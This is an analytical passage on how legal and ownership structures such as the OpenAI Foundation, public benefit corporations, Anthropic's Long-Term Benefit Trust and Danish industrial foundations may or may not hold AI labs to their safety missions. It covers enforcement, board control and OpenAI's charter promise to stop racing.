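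Musk announced an appeal and said the only open question was when the wrongdoing happened. He may struggle to reopen that question because higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said in court that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reports.

Musk also owned a competing lab, so he was an awkward defender of the charity's interests. A donor without a rival company would probably have struggled to pay for such a case. The two attorneys general now have most of the responsibility for supervising OpenAI's promises, but they have other work and can be replaced in elections.

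### What the Foundation did in 2026

The Foundation has used its money more visibly than its power over the company. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society cope with the dangers of AI, but Fortune (2026) notes that the commitment had no time frame. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

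The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, up from the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026). That $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the value of the Foundation's shares, and at that rate the $25 billion would last 25 years.

Safety research gets only part of the money. Taylor's plan covers medical research, jobs, community groups and "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, children's use of AI and independent testing of models. Three of the five senior people he named had worked at OpenAI, including co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme. Their experience may be useful, but they may be less willing than outsiders to fund independent criticism of the company.

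In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on testing AI. He has no vote on the company's board, so he became the second director who serves only the Foundation. Delaware had required the Foundation to have two such directors within a year. California had asked in its memorandum for a "current" director to fill that role. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have separated the two boards more than appointing a new one did.

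That month OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this as the company's decision, so it is not evidence that the Foundation's committee overruled anybody. The committee may still have influenced the decision, because managers who know it can block a release have a reason to withdraw a doubtful model first. If the committee openly blocked a model that Altman wanted to sell, that would be much better evidence of its independence.

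### Comparing OpenAI with hospitals and insurers

Insurers are the better guide to when a conversion matters. Blue Cross customers lost most where their insurer had market power that it might not have fully used as a nonprofit. A frontier lab with a lead can similarly use it for safety or to win more of the market. If the comparison holds, converting a leading lab is more dangerous than converting one that is struggling to keep up.

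Joynt's main finding, that hospitals became financially stronger without harming patients, is less reassuring when applied to AI, because a financially stronger lab can buy more chips and train larger models. In the models of an AI race, this raises the danger for everybody, even if the lab treats its own customers as well as before. Duggan's results are more relevant to this problem, because the people who lost most from privatisation were those who brought in the least money. People who never buy an AI subscription but would suffer in a catastrophe are in a similar position.

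OpenAI's conversion was also much more gradual than a hospital's. It took outside investment from 2019, released ChatGPT in 2022 and gave in to its staff and Microsoft in 2023, while a nonprofit legally controlled it. Comparing OpenAI before and after its October 2025 restructuring would therefore miss most of the change. If its behaviour hardly changed that month, the new structure might be harmless, or the old one might already have stopped working.

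A foundation that has sold its nonprofit hospital for cash loses nothing if the hospital later cuts its profits to improve care. The OpenAI Foundation still controls the business and owns a quarter of it, so each 10 percent rise in the company's value adds about $13 billion to the foundation's wealth. Its control gives its directors a chance to protect the mission, which directors of most hospital foundations don't have. But delaying a profitable model would also reduce the money available for curing diseases, so the directors may sincerely believe that releasing it is better for the charity.

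Researchers can't repeat Joynt's hospital study with AI labs. She and her colleagues had hundreds of similar hospitals and could count deaths. There is only one OpenAI, and the catastrophe it was founded to prevent has not happened. OpenAI's safety decisions are easier to observe, but researchers would still have to compare even a good record of them with what the same people would have done under the old structure.

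## Which ownership and legal structures hold a company to its mission

Founders who fear their company will drift from its mission can try to bind it in advance. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Lévesque (2026) points out that all three describe their purpose as benefiting humanity. But a stated purpose does little unless somebody can enforce it. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, so nobody outside Google can hold DeepMind to its mission.

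Four questions help in judging any such structure. Who can enforce the mission? Can anyone remove those people? Can investors or staff overrule them by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023? And has anyone used the structure to stop the company from doing something profitable?

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each should get.

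Suppose a board can release a model now and earn an extra $4 billion, or spend three months on tests that would slightly reduce the risk of a disaster. The law allows either choice if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. The law therefore protects directors who choose caution but hardly ever requires it. This protection is still useful because many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise profit.

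Only shareholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance competing interests. They must own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, so about 24,100 shares would be enough at that price. Someone who could be harmed by a reckless release but owns no shares has no claim under this law. Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, and its courts have decided almost no cases about the balancing duty.

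Reporting requirements are also weak. Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, and the company need not publish it. Many other states require a public report each year, but J. Haskell Murray's *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) found that fewer than a tenth of the companies he checked had produced one.

Anthropic does more than Delaware law requires by making its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and planning to publish one every year. The report measures progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the company's trust. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment. Daniela Amodei, its president, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, then gives examples such as new protein designs and faster Ebola reports. These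 are real benefits, but they don't show whether Anthropic has made a catastrophe less likely.

Investors don't seem to mind the legal form. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that ordinary venture capital firms were investing in PBCs, mostly at an early stage. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to humanity might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Investors still bought more than $90 billion of the shares in November. They may approve of the mission or expect it to cost them little, but we can't tell which from the share price.

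A company can also stop being a PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported that Musk's xAI, which started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. Delaware used to require a two-thirds shareholder vote for such a change, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough once the directors propose it. The need for directors to propose the change gives some protection at Anthropic, where a separate body chooses most of them.

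### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

A company can also give a separate board the job of guarding its mission. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. Its members largely chose their own successors, so Unilever couldn't just replace them with its own people. But Unilever controlled the finances and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

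The arrangement faced its first big public test in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there. The board sued, failed to get a court order against the sale, and settled. In 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing the chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever then turned its ice cream business into a separate company, Magnum. In December 2025 Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which meant the board's chair could not stay on.

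Two decades is a fairly long time for a promise to last after a takeover. But the board had no control over money or managers, and when it did something its owner really disliked, the owner found a way around it and eventually changed the rules about who could serve on it. The board's main recourse was to sue, and the court case moved more slowly than the sale it was meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

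Anthropic gave its guardians a much stronger position. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses directors of the company itself, and those directors oversee the budget and can dismiss the chief executive. The LTBT is a *purpose trust*, which means its trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

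The trust has been able to elect four of seven directors since February 2026, but one of those four seats needs an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust can therefore be sure of getting its own choice in only three.

In practice, the trust has held its board majority only briefly. It appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. So for several months, the people the trust was supposed to oversee could outvote its directors. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

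Five classes of shares divide the remaining power.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
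| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both without votes. Seven companies, most of which sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale.

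This structure mostly solves the problem that Hart and Zingales described, in which shareholders accept a harmful takeover bid. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still be unable to elect a director. Anthropic's public shareholders therefore have less power than those of an ordinary company to make it abandon its mission, but also less power to intervene if the founders abandon it.

The founders' motives are mixed. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion and would gain $48 million from each dollar added to the share price, whereas the trustees hold no shares.

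The founders' special share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain for 90 days. The public would then elect the three directors the founders now choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would divide into groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, so it should matter more as the founders leave.

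### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, but now only the trustees elect members of the trust, by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. They must tell the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before they appoint anybody. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the structure one of the most interesting governance experiments he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

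If the trustees stopped doing their job, few people could take them to court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the case is over. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and about a third or more have no votes, so 10 percent of the votes means about a billion shares. At the offer price, these would be worth more than $80 billion, around 40,000 times the stake a shareholder needs to sue over the PBC's balancing duty. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the terms without meeting this threshold, so the founders can sue their overseers more easily than almost anyone else can.

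Anthropic has changed the rules for overriding the trust more than once. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an earlier charter, changing the trust took either 85 percent of the voting power or a route that required 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let shareholders override the trust without its consent, but suspected that the trust's own agreement, then secret, contained such a provision. Anthropic published the agreement when it filed to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

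If he is right, the company has given formal votes to its employees, and employees were the group that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. This could be an advantage. Employees who joined because of the mission might resist a trust that had fallen under bad influence, and a vote is more orderly than a mass resignation. But Anthropic's staff also own shares, and they would be voting on the trust just when its caution was costing them money.

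Suppliers have no such vote, but their contracts could still put pressure on the board. Anthropic has promised to pay about $900 billion over many years, almost entirely for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Sharma suggests testing whether a company could pay for a 90-day delay to a launch. Anthropic's payments over 90 days would be about $17 billion. It had $131 billion in hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's reading, and expected to keep $117 billion from the share sales, so the payments would use about 7 percent of the total. Customers would also keep paying for existing models during the delay.

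Anthropic can therefore easily afford a short pause, which weakens any future claim that it had to release something. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because the $900 billion is more than three times the company's cash and it can only pay that amount if its revenue keeps growing.

### Defenders, critics and the missing test

The case for the trust depends on its trustees being independent. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of management and investors and chosen for a wide range of expertise, in its announcement of the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment. The other three are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four have reputations that don't depend on Anthropic, so they could probably oppose it without harming their standing.

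Mowshowitz accepts that the trust looks like a good governance body, but doesn't think it is an AI safety body. None of its four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees can hire advisers, and able outsiders may judge a company better than specialists who are friends with its staff. But a dispute about whether a model is safe enough to release would be highly technical, so the trustees would rely heavily on the people whose decision they were reviewing.

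Accounts differ on the trust's power over such a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy helps explain the difference. Normally, the chief executive and another senior official decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' AI already poses similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve.

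That is a sensible place for a veto, because a racing lab is most likely to justify exceeding its own limits by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. The veto's weakness is that it comes from a company policy that Anthropic often revises, while the trust's right to elect directors is in the charter and is much harder to change.

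The trust also hasn't had a real public test. The trustees have not publicly dismissed a director or blocked a release. They did not stop Anthropic from dropping the pledge in February 2026, the month in which Zinner says the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, but they may have agreed with the change, as some outside experts later did. They may have influence in private, as with OpenAI's safety committee, but outsiders can't tell whether they ever object.

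The filing gives some idea of the pressures the trust may have to resist. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic played down both the danger of extinction and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. It also presented self-improving AI as central to its business and warned that it would lose to rivals without it. He thought Anthropic had ruled out slowing frontier development unilaterally. A month later, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run without waiting for other labs. Companies emphasise different things to investors than to the public, and the delay suggests that the filing understated what Anthropic was prepared to do. But the delay was the chief executive's initiative, so it doesn't show that the trust could impose one against a chief executive's wishes.

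### Danish foundations

Denmark has much longer experience of companies with owners who can't sell their shares for personal gain. *Industrial foundations*, nonprofits that control ordinary businesses, are the main owners of the drug company Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. A founder permanently gives shares to the foundation and writes a charter that states its purpose. The foundation's directors usually choose their successors, but a public authority supervises them and can remove those who neglect their duties, a role the state doesn't have in Anthropic's trust.

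The evidence on foundation-owned companies is encouraging, and suggests that a business can do well under an owner with no personal interest in profit. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark kept the same owners for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed more cautiously and survived longer than other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed companies under foundation control performed no worse than others.

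But founders are more likely to give a company to a foundation if it is already strong enough to last. Suppose that half of 100 companies are strong, with an 80 percent chance of surviving the next 30 years, and half are weak, with a 20 percent chance. If the founders of ten strong companies set up foundations, 80 percent of the foundation-owned companies will survive. Only about 47 percent of the other 90 will, since most are weak. Foundation ownership would look very effective even though it had no effect on survival in this example. Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they can't observe everything the founders knew.

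The Danish studies also measure the wrong kind of success for a breakaway lab, since a racing lab wants survival and steady profits too. A company that borrows little and plans for decades may well be more careful, but most industrial foundations exist to keep a business going and give away some of its profits. They rarely have to decide whether a profitable product is too dangerous to sell.

Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can hold firm control of a company and is likely to use that control to make the company compete harder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the company's shares but 77 percent of the votes. In 2025, after losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the company replaced its chief executive. That autumn the chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster change to make the company more competitive.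 The foundation's own chair took over. Nobody could overrule the foundation by selling shares or threatening to resign, whereas OpenAI's board gave in to pressure from employees and investors in 2023.

The OpenAI Foundation, which also combines about a quarter of the shares with control of the board, faces a similar temptation.

### Labs with nothing to sell

A lab can avoid much of the commercial pressure if it has no customers. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it would have no quarterly sales targets to meet and no product launches to rush in response to a rival's. But nobody outside the company could enforce this plan, which depended on the founders and on investors willing to wait.

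Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue. They presumably expected an enormous return eventually, so the plan postponed commercial pressure without removing it. The plan also didn't keep the company from losing people. Meta tried to buy the company that year, then hired Daniel Gross, one of its three founders. By November 2025 Sutskever was saying publicly that the plan might change, because he thought superintelligence might take longer than expected and saw value in letting people experience powerful AI before superintelligence arrived.

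As his second reason suggests, a lab without products can't show that strict safeguards are compatible with commercial success, or offer customers an alternative to a careless competitor. It has no release to delay, so it can't make the kind of sacrifice Anthropic made over Mythos. Safe Superintelligence was also not among the six companies that signed the White House accord.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, goes further and has no investors who expect a profit. Its donors can stop giving and its staff can leave, but nobody there gets rich by releasing something early. However, its roughly $200 million from Canada and Germany, though a large sum for a research institute, is only about 2 percent of the $10 billion that Amodei expected a frontier training run to cost within a few years of 2024. LawZero could spend all of it and still not train a model that competes with Google's.

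That may not matter for the system LawZero plans to build, which would have no goals of its own. Other labs could use it to check their AI agents, and LawZero could be useful without matching those labs' capabilities in everything. But the labs would have to want the system, and LawZero can't pressure them to adopt it by competing for their customers.

Influence on governments seems to depend much less on products. Bengio advises governments because of his scientific reputation, and he can support strict laws without being suspected of trying to handicap a competitor. Anthropic's lobbying has always attracted that suspicion. So the founders' claim that people need a frontier lab to influence the industry is strongest for demonstrating safeguards and weakest for arguing for laws. A researcher who is best at persuading legislators gives up little by not working at a frontier lab.

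### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

All these structures are meant to keep one lab careful while the race goes on. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addressed the race itself by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

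Keeping such a promise could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's baseline model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. The actual benefit might be smaller, because the leading lab could use OpenAI's help, and perhaps its chips, to go faster. It might also be larger if that lab used its larger lead to work on safety, as OpenAI hoped when it wrote the charter.

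OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions apply. This is a problem because it would have to judge that a rival shared its values and took safety seriously just when doing so would mean giving up the biggest opportunity in its history. A lab in Tan's saviour's trap, sure that its own system is the safer one, will never find a rival careful enough to deserve its help. The history of distrust between OpenAI and Anthropic makes the problem worse.

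The two-year forecast is just as easy to dispute. If a rival has the same chance of success every month, a 50 percent chance over two years means a monthly chance of about 2.8 percent. The promise wouldn't apply at 2.5 percent a month, which gives a two-year chance of 46 percent, but it would at 3.2 percent, which gives 54 percent. Nobody can estimate the arrival of AGI that precisely, and people don't agree on what would count as AGI. Rivals also keep their best evidence secret. Anthropic had Mythos for months before the public could use it, and OpenAI could not have known exactly how capable it was.

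OpenAI would also need to know that it was behind. If two labs were nearly tied, each could believe it would finish first, and neither would stop even if both had made the same promise. The clause works best when one lab is far ahead, but that is also when the trailing lab has the least effect on the race.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Anybody at OpenAI who believed him, and thought Anthropic careful, had an argument for invoking the clause then, but OpenAI continued to compete. The clause had come closest to being tested in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Amodei about merging the two companies. He declined. The directors had the legal authority to propose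 a merger, but the staff and investors whose cooperation it required wanted Altman back.

Even a board that wanted to keep the promise could run into antitrust law, because the promise is to stop competing with another company. Regulators would have to approve a merger. Employees who expected to become rich might leave for a third lab, reducing the benefit of keeping the promise.

OpenAI made a similar trigger more credible when money depended on it. Some of Microsoft's rights once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim. OpenAI's charter has no equivalent panel to decide when its promise to stop racing applies. METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, so an outside body may soon be able to compare the two labs without revealing either one's secrets to the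 other. OpenAI would still have to let that body decide when the promise applies, and give somebody the right to sue if OpenAI kept racing.
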